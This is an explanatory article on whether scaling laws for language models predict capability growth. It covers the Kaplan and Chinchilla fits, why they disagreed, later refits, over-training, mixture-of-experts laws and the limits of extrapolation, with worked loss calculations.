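# Whether scaling laws for language models predict capability growth, and how far past trends can be extrapolated

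## What scaling laws are, and what it would take for them to predict capability

Scaling laws for language models are fitted formulas that relate how well a model predicts text to the size of the model, the amount of text it is trained on and the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers found in the late 2010s that the relation is smooth enough to extrapolate, so a set of small training runs can give a usable forecast of how well a large model will predict text. Developers use the formulas to plan their spending. Forecasters and governments have also used them to judge what future AI systems will be able to do. That judgment requires several steps beyond forecasting how well a model predicts text, and any of those steps can fail even when the formula is accurate.

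### Training a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), one of the founding studies of the subject, used web pages containing 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The models in that study had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode vocabulary and word position, and current systems have far more.

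Pretraining sets these numbers, which start out random. A training program shows the model a passage, checks what probability the model gave to the actual next token, and adjusts every parameter slightly to raise that probability. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Post-training then turns the text predictor into something like an assistant. It includes both further training on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to a good result. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says roughly that pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

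Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Kaplan and colleagues derived a rule of thumb for pretraining by counting these operations. Each parameter requires about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more when the program works out the correction, for a total of about six. A model with a billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

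The measure of success in pretraining is the loss, or cross-entropy, which is the average penalty for a model's predictions on text it did not train on. The penalty for each word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. Raschka uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. If the model is given the first three words and assigns "chocolate" a probability of 0.25, the penalty is 1.39. At a probability of 0.5 the penalty would be 0.69, and at 0.01 it would be 4.61.

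Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is a little easier to picture. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives losses for the company's own models. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. Its perplexity was then e^0.99, or 2.69, so on average it was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91 (perplexity 2.48), and a later model, whose mathematical results startled the company's researchers, had a loss of about 0.76 (perplexity 2.14). These differences look small, and much of the argument over scaling is about how much they matter.

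A loss is hard to interpret without knowing the text used to measure it. OpenAI measured its figures on its own codebase, and a different text or a different way of splitting text into tokens would give different numbers for the same model.

### Power laws, and why developers wanted them

A large training run is too expensive to rehearse, so developers want to predict the result beforehand and to know whether to spend on a bigger model or more text. GPT-4, for example, occupied around 25,000 specialised chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked figures reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), then at the Chinese company Baidu, wanted to estimate the data and compute that a given advance would require. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image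 classification and speech recognition on slices of a dataset, each about twice the size of the last, and in all four fields the error fell along a power law. Better network designs shifted the curve down without making it steeper. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, then concentrated on language and on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They found separate power laws for parameters, data and compute, with the compute relation holding over eight orders of magnitude. Their practical question was how to divide a fixed compute budget, and Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, still describes that division as the core purpose of scaling laws.

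In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. In the 2020 study, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, as long as data was not the bottleneck. The table gives the losses that the study's fit implies for four model sizes, and the next section gives the formula.

| Parameters | Logarithm of parameters (base 10) | Loss | Logarithm of loss (base 10) |
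|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6 | 4.02 | 0.604 |
| 10 million | 7 | 3.37 | 0.528 |
| 100 million | 8 | 2.83 | 0.452 |
| 1 billion | 9 | 2.38 | 0.376 |

Each row has ten times the parameters of the row above and 0.84 times the loss. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each time the logarithm of the parameters rises by 1, the logarithm of the loss falls by 0.076. These equal steps form a straight line, which is why researchers plot scaling laws on logarithmic axes. The straight line can make the trend look better than it does on ordinary axes, where the gains shrink. The first tenfold increase in the table lowers the loss by about 0.6, and the last lowers it by less than 0.5.

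The straight line cannot continue forever either, because text is not fully predictable, even for an ideal reader. Some loss is therefore irreducible, however large the model. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data but wrote that one had to come before the loss reached zero. Hestness and colleagues also expected learning curves to reach a region where irreducible error dominates. Nobody knows how large the irreducible loss is for the text that developers now use as a test, and OpenAI lists this among the weaknesses of its own measure.

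### Scaling laws contain no dates

A scaling law predicts the loss a model would reach if someone trained it with a given number of parameters on a given number of tokens. It doesn't predict whether or when anyone will train such a model. A trend over time, such as Moore's law (the long-run doubling of transistors on a chip), describes how results have changed over the years. People often confuse scaling laws with trends over time, which makes forecasts less accurate.

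In the 2020 study, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89, a drop of about 11 percent. If a chip shortage stretched the time developers need to increase compute tenfold from two years to five, the loss would fall two and a half times more slowly, even though the scaling law would be the same.

OpenAI's loss figures show how badly a trend can mislead when its causes change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, plots the figures against release dates and fits two straight segments. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate, but takes about one at the later rate. A forecast that extended the 2022–2025 line would have been wrong by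 a wide margin, but this would not have been evidence against any scaling law, because the plot does not include inputs such as training compute. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-running research and compute investments, with a smaller contribution from automation, which the plot cannot confirm or refute. Raschka asks for the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would be much closer to a test of a scaling law, though improvements in method between models would still confound it.

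Trends can also break because developers make different choices. Each main GPT release up to GPT-4 was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue that trend. According to estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, cited in Transformer, GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. The trend in model size had stopped for the moment, but it was still unknown what a 10²⁷ FLOP run would have achieved.

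### From inputs to useful work

To get from a scaling law to a statement such as "AI systems will do this kind of job by that year", a forecaster has to establish four things:

- how fast the inputs will grow;
- what loss those inputs will buy;
- what scores on tasks go with that loss;
- what useful work goes with those scores.

Scaling laws in the strict sense cover only the step from inputs to loss. The evidence for the other steps is different in kind and mostly weaker.

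Formulas fitted to small training runs can't predict how fast inputs will grow, because that depends on chips, power, data and money. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold every year, which he considers unrealistic. Releasing one every three years would require about fivefold growth a year, which is still ambitious.

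Predicting task scores from loss is also hard because loss averages over every token in the test text, and most tokens have little to do with whether a model can, say, find a flaw in a program. And post-training raises scores in ways that pretraining loss doesn't measure. Some forecasters therefore avoid using loss. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of predicting how well language models perform as agents, carrying out tasks with some autonomy. Some of the methods predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict an intermediate measure of general ability, such as a common factor extracted from many benchmarks, and then use it to predict the score. A direct method has fewer parts to estimate, but it still assumes that the past relationship between compute or release date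 and scores will continue.

A model can also do well on a test without being useful at a job. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018, language models exceeded human performance on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. Current models are useful for a great deal, but the reason for that gap still largely applies. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) observes that benchmarks mostly consist of self-contained tasks with a clear goal and an easily checked answer, whereas office work depends on other people and other tasks, and the goal may change halfway through.

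Errors in these steps compound. If each of the four has an 80 percent chance of being about right, and the errors are independent, the whole forecast has a 41 percent chance of being about right. The errors are surely not fully independent. For example, a shortage of chips pushes researchers to find methods that need less compute, which offsets part of the shortfall. But a forecast that includes only the small error of its loss curve still leaves out most of its uncertainty.

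An error can grow or shrink from one step of the prediction to the next. With the 2020 exponent, misjudging future compute by a factor of ten changes the predicted loss by only about 11 percent, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were just 8 percent apart on OpenAI's measure. This comparison is only an illustration, because the exponent comes from web pages and the losses come from code. Still, it shows why a forecast can predict loss accurately and give a very poor idea of what the model will be able to do.

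### What people conclude from the curves

Pachocki's post for OpenAI is perhaps the most direct statement of the view that falling loss justifies expecting further gains in capability. He argues that pretraining builds the underlying ability and that later techniques mostly draw it out. He presents GPT-2's coherent paragraphs, GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples, and GPT-4's good use of step-by-step reasoning as progress on a single measure, loss. Loss has stayed usable across the whole series, while benchmarks stop being informative and need replacing. Based on the recent record, he expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

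He also concedes that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and that he does not know what the next ones will be. So the argument is a reason to expect new abilities, but it is little help in predicting what they will be or how dangerous. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, makes a narrower claim in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He accepts that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

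Critics who think loss is the wrong quantity start from that omission. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that OpenAI's base models differed little in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and from the shift to models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI acknowledges in its own post that such reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering the loss. On this view, a forecaster who tracked only loss would have missed most of that progress.

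A separate objection is that developers may be unable to keep moving along the loss curve, even if the curve itself holds. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs are the path to more advanced AI, even as evidence grew that this path "may be hitting a wall". The lukewarm reception of GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, seemed to support this warning. Transformer argued that scaling had only paused, because developers had run short of chips and had found cheaper ways to improve performance. The losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 favour that explanation. They were well below GPT-4.5's, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining had stopped producing gains. Until developers publish training compute alongside their losses, outsiders cannot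 tell how much of the fall came from larger inputs and how much from better methods, or how much more improvement the same spending would bring.

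## How parameters, data and compute determine the loss

OpenAI published its loss figures without the parameters, data and compute behind them, so public knowledge of how these inputs determine loss comes mostly from two studies of much smaller models, by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and a DeepMind team in 2022. The studies disagreed on whether developers should use additional compute mainly to train a larger model or to train on more text. For about two years, developers largely followed the 2020 study's advice to favor larger models, which later work overturned.

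### The 2020 laws

Besides the number of parameters, Kaplan and colleagues varied the amount of text (from 22 million to 23 billion tokens), the length of the passages, the shape of the network and the batch size, which is the amount of text processed between updates to the parameters. Shape had little effect on the loss. A network of 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a network of 48 narrower ones. The loss depended strongly on scale, which consists of parameters, data and compute, and they fitted a separate power law to each of the three for cases where the other two were not limiting the model.

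| Input | Fitted law for the loss | Increase that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | about 9,000-fold |
| Tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | about 1,500-fold |
| Compute, C | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | about a million-fold |

The compute law measures compute in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each) and applies when the developer picks the best model size for each budget. The large constants have no deep meaning, since they change with the vocabulary and the way of splitting text into tokens. The exponents determine how fast the loss falls, and all three are small.

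Kaplan and colleagues found that the number of parameters that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute grows as C^0.73, while the amount of training data grows as C^0.27. Ten times the compute therefore calls for a model about 5.4 times larger, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. They argued that large models learn more from each token, so reaching a given loss takes less compute with a very large model, stopped about 10 percent above its eventual loss, than with a smaller one trained almost to its limit. They estimated that stopping early reaches the same loss with 65 percent less compute than the usual practice.

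Developers accordingly made models larger without training them on more data. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens, while MT-NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. If data grows with compute only as C^0.27, a model will eventually have seen too little text to reach the loss that the compute law predicts for it. They calculated that the two predictions start to contradict each other at around 10⁴ petaflop-days, or a little under 10²⁴ FLOP, with a trillion parameters and a loss of about 1.7, though the compute and parameter figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. In 2020 they described this point as many orders of magnitude away. Gopher,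 which DeepMind presented in 2021, used about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than half of the estimated compute.

### Chinchilla

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) re-estimated the best split of compute between parameters and data, using three methods. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million.

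One was to train each size of model for four different lengths of time and read off, at every level of compute, which run had the lowest loss. Another was to fix nine compute budgets, between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and train models of many sizes on each. Compute is about 6ND, so on a fixed budget a larger model gets fewer tokens. A plot of loss against size then has the shape of a valley, because the smallest models lack capacity and the largest have seen too little text. The bottom of the valley marks the best size for that budget. For the remaining method they fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs:

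L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, a floor that the separate laws of 2020 lacked. The term A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best number of parameters grows with compute as C^0.50 from the training curves, C^0.49 from the valleys and C^0.46 from the formula. The earlier study had estimated C^0.73. So when a model doubles in size, its training tokens should roughly double too. From the training curves, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, which means 20 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 21 trillion for a model with 1 trillion. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues also repeated the valley method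 on a second collection of web text and on computer code, and got exponents of 0.50 and 0.53.

The 2020 law's exponent of 0.73 and the 2022 training curves' exponent of 0.5 imply model sizes that move further apart as compute grows. At 10²¹ FLOP, the 2020 law implies a model of 4.68 billion parameters and the 2022 curves imply 2.86 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss. At Gopher's compute budget, which is 576 times larger, the two rules imply roughly 480 billion and 67 billion parameters.

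"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also tested its rule at Gopher's compute budget. Its methods put the best model size for that budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and the researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a penalty of 0.05 for limited size and 0.25 for limited text, for a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla's size penalty is slightly higher, at 0.08, but its text penalty is much lower, at 0.16, for a loss of 1.94.

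Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large and varied test collection. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0, and did worse in only four subjects. On 62 BIG-bench tasks, it averaged 65.1 percent against Gopher's 54.4. Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, so it also takes much less compute to run.

Several things weaken the comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher. Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text, which was therefore more likely to include test passages, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the text-prediction results. DeepMind had also switched to a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and its own experiments showed that this change alone improved performance. Two large runs are also limited evidence for a general law. Hoffmann and colleagues observed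 that the line for optimal model size bent slightly at high compute, so even their rule might overestimate how large the biggest models should be.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed how the 2020 study set the learning rate, which determines how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Developers usually lower this rate gradually over a training run. The study used the same long schedule for every run, so models measured partway through had not yet benefited from the lower rate, and short runs looked worse than they should have.

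Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested that explanation with over 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) and found that it accounted for little of the gap. They first imitated the 2020 procedure and recovered its high exponent, then removed its peculiarities one at a time. The table gives the exponent for the optimal number of parameters after each change, on two web text datasets.

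| Procedure | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also fit the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Constant rate after warmup, but tune the optimiser for each model size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This layer uses little of a large model's compute, but leaving it out understated the compute of the smallest models by up to about 90 percent. Warmup is an opening phase in which the learning rate climbs from near zero. In the 2020 study it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the entire optimal training run for some small models. Those models had to train on extra text to finish warmup,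 so the optimal amount of text looked too high at small scale and seemed to grow too slowly with scale. The batch size was also too large for small models, which got only a few hundred parameter updates. Kaplan and colleagues corrected for this afterward, which lowered their headline exponent from 0.88 to 0.73.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, explained most of the discrepancy more simply. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the parameters that encode vocabulary and word position because the trend looked cleaner without them. These make up half of the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters, but are negligible in a model with billions. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for models as small as Kaplan's and counted parameters as Kaplan had. The fitted exponent came out between 0.74 and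 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the vocabulary and position parameters.

The two explanations are more compatible than they might seem. Pearce and Song were accounting for the corrected exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues had more to explain because they were accounting for the uncorrected 0.88. Both attribute much of the error to small models, where details that hardly matter at scale can change the slope of the fitted line.

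A scaling law can fit its data closely and still have the wrong exponent, which should worry forecasters. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 procedure, a straight line on logarithmic axes accounted for at least 99.8 percent of the variation in optimal model size on both collections of text, even though the exponent was wrong.

Pearce and Song also explained why estimates of how fast loss falls with compute differ. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss, without a floor, and their uncorrected fit gave an exponent of 0.057. The Chinchilla formula, with constants from the refit described below, implies an exponent of about 0.18 for the part of the loss above the floor. Over a limited range of small models, a slow fall towards zero looks much like a faster fall towards a floor, but the two lead to very different forecasts far outside that range.

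### Refitting the formula

The training curves and the valleys pointed to about 20 tokens per parameter, but the constants in the Chinchilla formula implied far more text. For a trillion-parameter model, the formula gave 94 trillion tokens, while the training curves gave 21 trillion. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) investigated why. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 runs from the graphics file of a plot in the Chinchilla paper, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot.

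Their refit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.35, B = 2,085 and β = 0.37. Two mistakes explained most of the difference from the published constants. The original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the loss attributed to limited text by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The program that searched for the best constants had also stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed. The early stop also explained why the paper's error bars were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

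The refitted formula agrees with the ratio of 20, and it's easy to check why. At the best split of a fixed budget, moving a little compute from parameters to tokens must neither raise nor lower the loss. Substituting D = C/6N into the formula and setting the derivative to zero turns this into a simple condition:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

For Chinchilla, the refitted constants give 0.028 for both parameters and tokens, so its split between the two was about right. The published constants give 0.028 for parameters and 0.046 for tokens, which would mean that Chinchilla was trained on much too little text.

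### A worked example

With the published constants, Chinchilla's penalty for limited size is 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or 0.083, and its penalty for limited text is 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or 0.163. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of 1.94. A model with ten times the parameters (700 billion) and ten times the tokens (14 trillion) would take a hundred times the compute to train. Its penalties would be 0.038 and 0.086, and its loss would be 1.81. The reducible part of the loss, which is the sum of the two penalties, would halve from 0.247 to 0.124.

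The table repeats the calculation with the unrounded constants and the refitted ones, and adds a small model for comparison.

| | Published constants | Unrounded original | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.58 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 100 times Chinchilla's compute | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Gain from the hundredfold increase | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

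For the small model, which is well inside the range of the experiments, the unrounded and refitted formulas agree to the second decimal. But their floors, the losses that no model could get below, differ by 0.12. That is as large as the drop in loss the published formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. The published formula predicts a loss of 1.81 for the model with a hundred times the compute, which is very slightly below the refitted formula's floor.

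Besiroglu and colleagues attach a standard error of 0.03 to their estimate of the floor, so its value is still uncertain after the refit. The floor is hard to measure because no run comes near it. Several combinations of floor and exponents can fit the same points, and a higher floor with a steeper approach looks much like a lower floor with a gentler one. This hardly matters for choosing a model size, but it matters a lot for estimating how much improvement is left. After the hundredfold increase, the published constants leave 0.12 of reducible loss and the refit leaves 0.07.

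The form of the equation is also open to question. Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla formula adds the two penalties, so extra text lowers a small model's loss by exactly as much as a large model's. In Kaplan and colleagues' earlier joint formula for parameters and data, extra text helps larger models more. *Skaling* (2026) combines the two approaches. On one collection of training runs, its formula cut the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two thirds compared with Chinchilla's, and the error in extrapolating to more data by more than half. At the farthest points in that collection, however, the two formulas did about equally well.

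### Steady gains need exponentially growing inputs

Under a power law, each equal percentage cut in the loss requires multiplying the inputs by the same factor, so steady progress needs exponentially growing inputs. If the loss has a floor, the same holds for the reducible part, which is the loss above that floor. Halving the reducible part takes roughly 90 times the compute with the published constants and 50 times with the refitted ones, and each further halving multiplies the compute by the same factor.

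Equal absolute steps are more expensive still. Starting from Chinchilla and using the published constants, with parameters and tokens growing equally:

| Fall in loss | Multiple of the previous compute |
|---|---|
| 1.94 to 1.89 | 4.5 |
| 1.89 to 1.84 | 7 |
| 1.84 to 1.79 | 16 |
| 1.79 to 1.74 | 134 |

A fifth step is impossible because less than 0.05 of reducible loss remains. These figures are calculated from the formula and are not a forecast. The last row is at about 70,000 times Chinchilla's compute, and the constants are not nearly accurate enough to extrapolate that far. The calculation also assumes a fixed method. A better network design or better data can lower the curve, so that reaching the same loss takes less compute.

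Whether this is a problem depends on how much more useful a small fall in loss makes a model. If usefulness grew in proportion to the loss removed, progress would slow unless spending grew enormously. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that what matters might instead be the loss's distance from its floor, so even a small reduction could represent a large improvement in quality. We can't tell from the scaling laws which is right, because they don't measure usefulness.

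### Why developers now train far past the optimum

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it does not account for the compute needed to use the model after training. A trained model needs about two operations per parameter for every token it processes, and a popular model may process trillions of tokens, so a smaller model saves compute on each one.

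Under the refitted formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's size, would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or 104 per parameter, to match Chinchilla's loss. Training it would take about 30 percent more compute. But the smaller model would use half as much compute per token once deployed, so the savings would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. The extra training compute is modest because, for a fixed compute budget, loss changes little with model size near the optimum. Kaplan and colleagues had likewise found that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss.

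Developers who deliberately train a model on more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 are said to over-train it. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) calculated the best ratio for different volumes of use and found that quality kept improving as the ratio rose, in experiments on small models that went up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which covers models whose parameters anyone can download, the ratio grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, and recent models were at about 400 tokens per parameter, 20 times Chinchilla's level. Individual models vary widely around that trend. In the data behind it, Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, Qwen2-72B has a ratio of 96 and Nemotron-4 340B, from the same month in 2024, has 26.

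Over-training makes the standard formulas less reliable, because most of the runs behind them were near the optimal ratio. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* found that the Chinchilla fitting procedure overestimates how much extra text helps in extremely data-heavy runs, so the calculation above probably slightly underestimates the smaller model's loss. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) likewise found that laws fitted only to compute-optimal runs predict over-trained models less well. Including over-trained models in the fit can correct this, and *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) reports that loss remains predictable in that range. But because a developer who cares about running costs will accept a higher loss than the same compute could have achieved, outsiders can no longer predict a model's loss from its published training budget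 alone.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The 2020 and 2022 laws describe dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Its active parameters, those used on a given token, are therefore only part of its total. Compute depends on the active parameters, so N in 6ND must count only those. The model's capacity to store what it has learned depends more on the total.

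An early study of mixture-of-experts models, from 2022, repeated a mistake made with dense models by training every model on the same number of tokens. It found that the benefit of adding experts shrank as models grew. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the fixed amount of text had made experts look less useful than they were. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) summarizes later work that varied the amount of text and found that mixture-of-experts models can consistently beat dense ones, given a suitable configuration and enough compute.

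Newer laws also account for sparsity, which measures how much of the model stays idle on a given token. The law in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) keeps Chinchilla's two penalties, using the total number of parameters for model size, and adds one term for sparsity alone and one for sparsity and size together. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) uses this formula with a different definition of sparsity and fits it to new training runs. In those fits, at each of five compute budgets, sparser models had more total parameters at the optimum, fewer active parameters and a lower loss. A forecast that puts a modern sparse model's training compute into Chinchilla's formula for dense models will therefore tend to overestimate the loss.

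It is less clear whether sparsity makes the curve steeper or only lowers it. A steeper curve would make every later increase in compute more effective, whereas a lower one is a one-time gain. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical analysis, identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants and leaves the exponents unchanged. This would be consistent with what Hestness and colleagues found for better network designs in 2017.

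The ratio of tokens to parameters also becomes ambiguous for sparse models. Epoch AI counts tokens per active parameter, so some of the rise it reports may come from developers' move to models with few active parameters, as well as from longer training. Sparsity can also lower the loss without improving performance on every task. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) varied the number of experts and how many of them handle each token. Performance on tasks that depend on memorised facts improved with more total parameters. Performance on reasoning tasks was best at around 20 tokens per parameter and got worse when the ratio fell too low. Among models with the same pretraining loss, those that used more experts per token reasoned better.

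## How far the loss curve has been extrapolated, and why it holds

Researchers fitted the formulas for loss to completed training runs. Forecasters use these formulas to predict the loss of future runs, which are usually far larger than any in the fit. The extrapolation factor is the training compute of the predicted run divided by that of the largest run used to fit the formula.

### Predictions of large runs from small ones

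The best-known test is GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI trained smaller models with the same method, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted a power law with a floor to their final losses and predicted GPT-4's loss shortly after the run began, without using partial results. It measured loss on code from its own codebase, which was not in the training data. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys fits of this kind, puts the whole range of compute at about ten orders of magnitude, so the small models covered roughly six and the prediction extrapolated over the other four.

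OpenAI reported "high accuracy" but gave no error figure. It also withheld the model's size, its training compute and the constants of the fitted curve, and it published the prediction together with the outcome, so outsiders cannot verify the result.

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* reports a shorter extrapolation, which others can check because the researchers released their experimental results. They fitted a formula to five small runs, the largest with 411 million parameters, and used it to predict the losses of two much larger runs. They say one of these needed 300 times more compute, but that figure compares it with all five small runs combined. The table instead compares each predicted run with the largest single run in its fit.

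| Predicted run | Extrapolation factor | Error in the loss | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 10,000 | no figure published | OpenAI |
| 1.4 billion parameters, 900 billion tokens | about 370 | 0.7 percent | anyone |
| 6.9 billion parameters, 138 billion tokens | about 280 | 0.7 percent | anyone |

The two smaller tests were somewhat easier than a real forecast. The researchers tried several configurations of the large models and kept the best, which a developer with money for only one large run could not do. They also discarded some small models that had done better than the trend.

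An error of 0.7 percent is small next to the 8 percent difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's measure. But loss falls so slowly with compute that, using the published Chinchilla constants, a 0.7 percent error in Chinchilla's loss corresponds to an error of about 45 percent in its training compute. A developer could use a forecast this accurate to detect that a large run has gone badly wrong, but not to detect a modest improvement in method.

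### Why the loss might follow a power law

The loss curve may have held over many orders of magnitude because of some deeper regularity. Theorists have proposed several, and their theories differ on what would end the trend.

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) starts from the problem of approximating a smooth function of d variables. A model can do this by dividing the input space into small cells and fitting a linear function in each.

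- If each cell has width s, filling the space takes about s^(−d) cells.
- The number of parameters, N, limits the number of cells, so s shrinks as N^(−1/d).
- A straight piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s², and the loss grows with the square of the miss, or s⁴.
- The loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d).

Raw text has a huge number of dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan suppose that a network compresses it to the few that matter for predicting the next token, and d counts only those. The 2020 exponent of 0.076 would then imply about 53 dimensions. Halving the width of the cells would take 2⁵³ times as many parameters. The largest model in the 2020 study was about two million times the size of the smallest, which would make its cells only 24 percent narrower. On this theory, the trend looks smooth because even such a large increase in size changes the resolution only slightly.

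The theory did well when Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks, where they could control the number of dimensions. It did worse on language, where they measured at least 90 dimensions inside GPT-type models instead of the 53 implied by the measured exponent of 0.076. The theory allows for a mismatch, because 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent when a function has simple structure that makes it easier to learn. But with 90 or more dimensions, that limit is at most 0.044, which does little to explain a measured value of 0.076.

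Sharma and Kaplan expect the law to last longer when d is large, and to end at a floor if the text is partly random, but they do not claim that it must continue. It could end earlier if further progress required distinctions along dimensions that smaller models could ignore.

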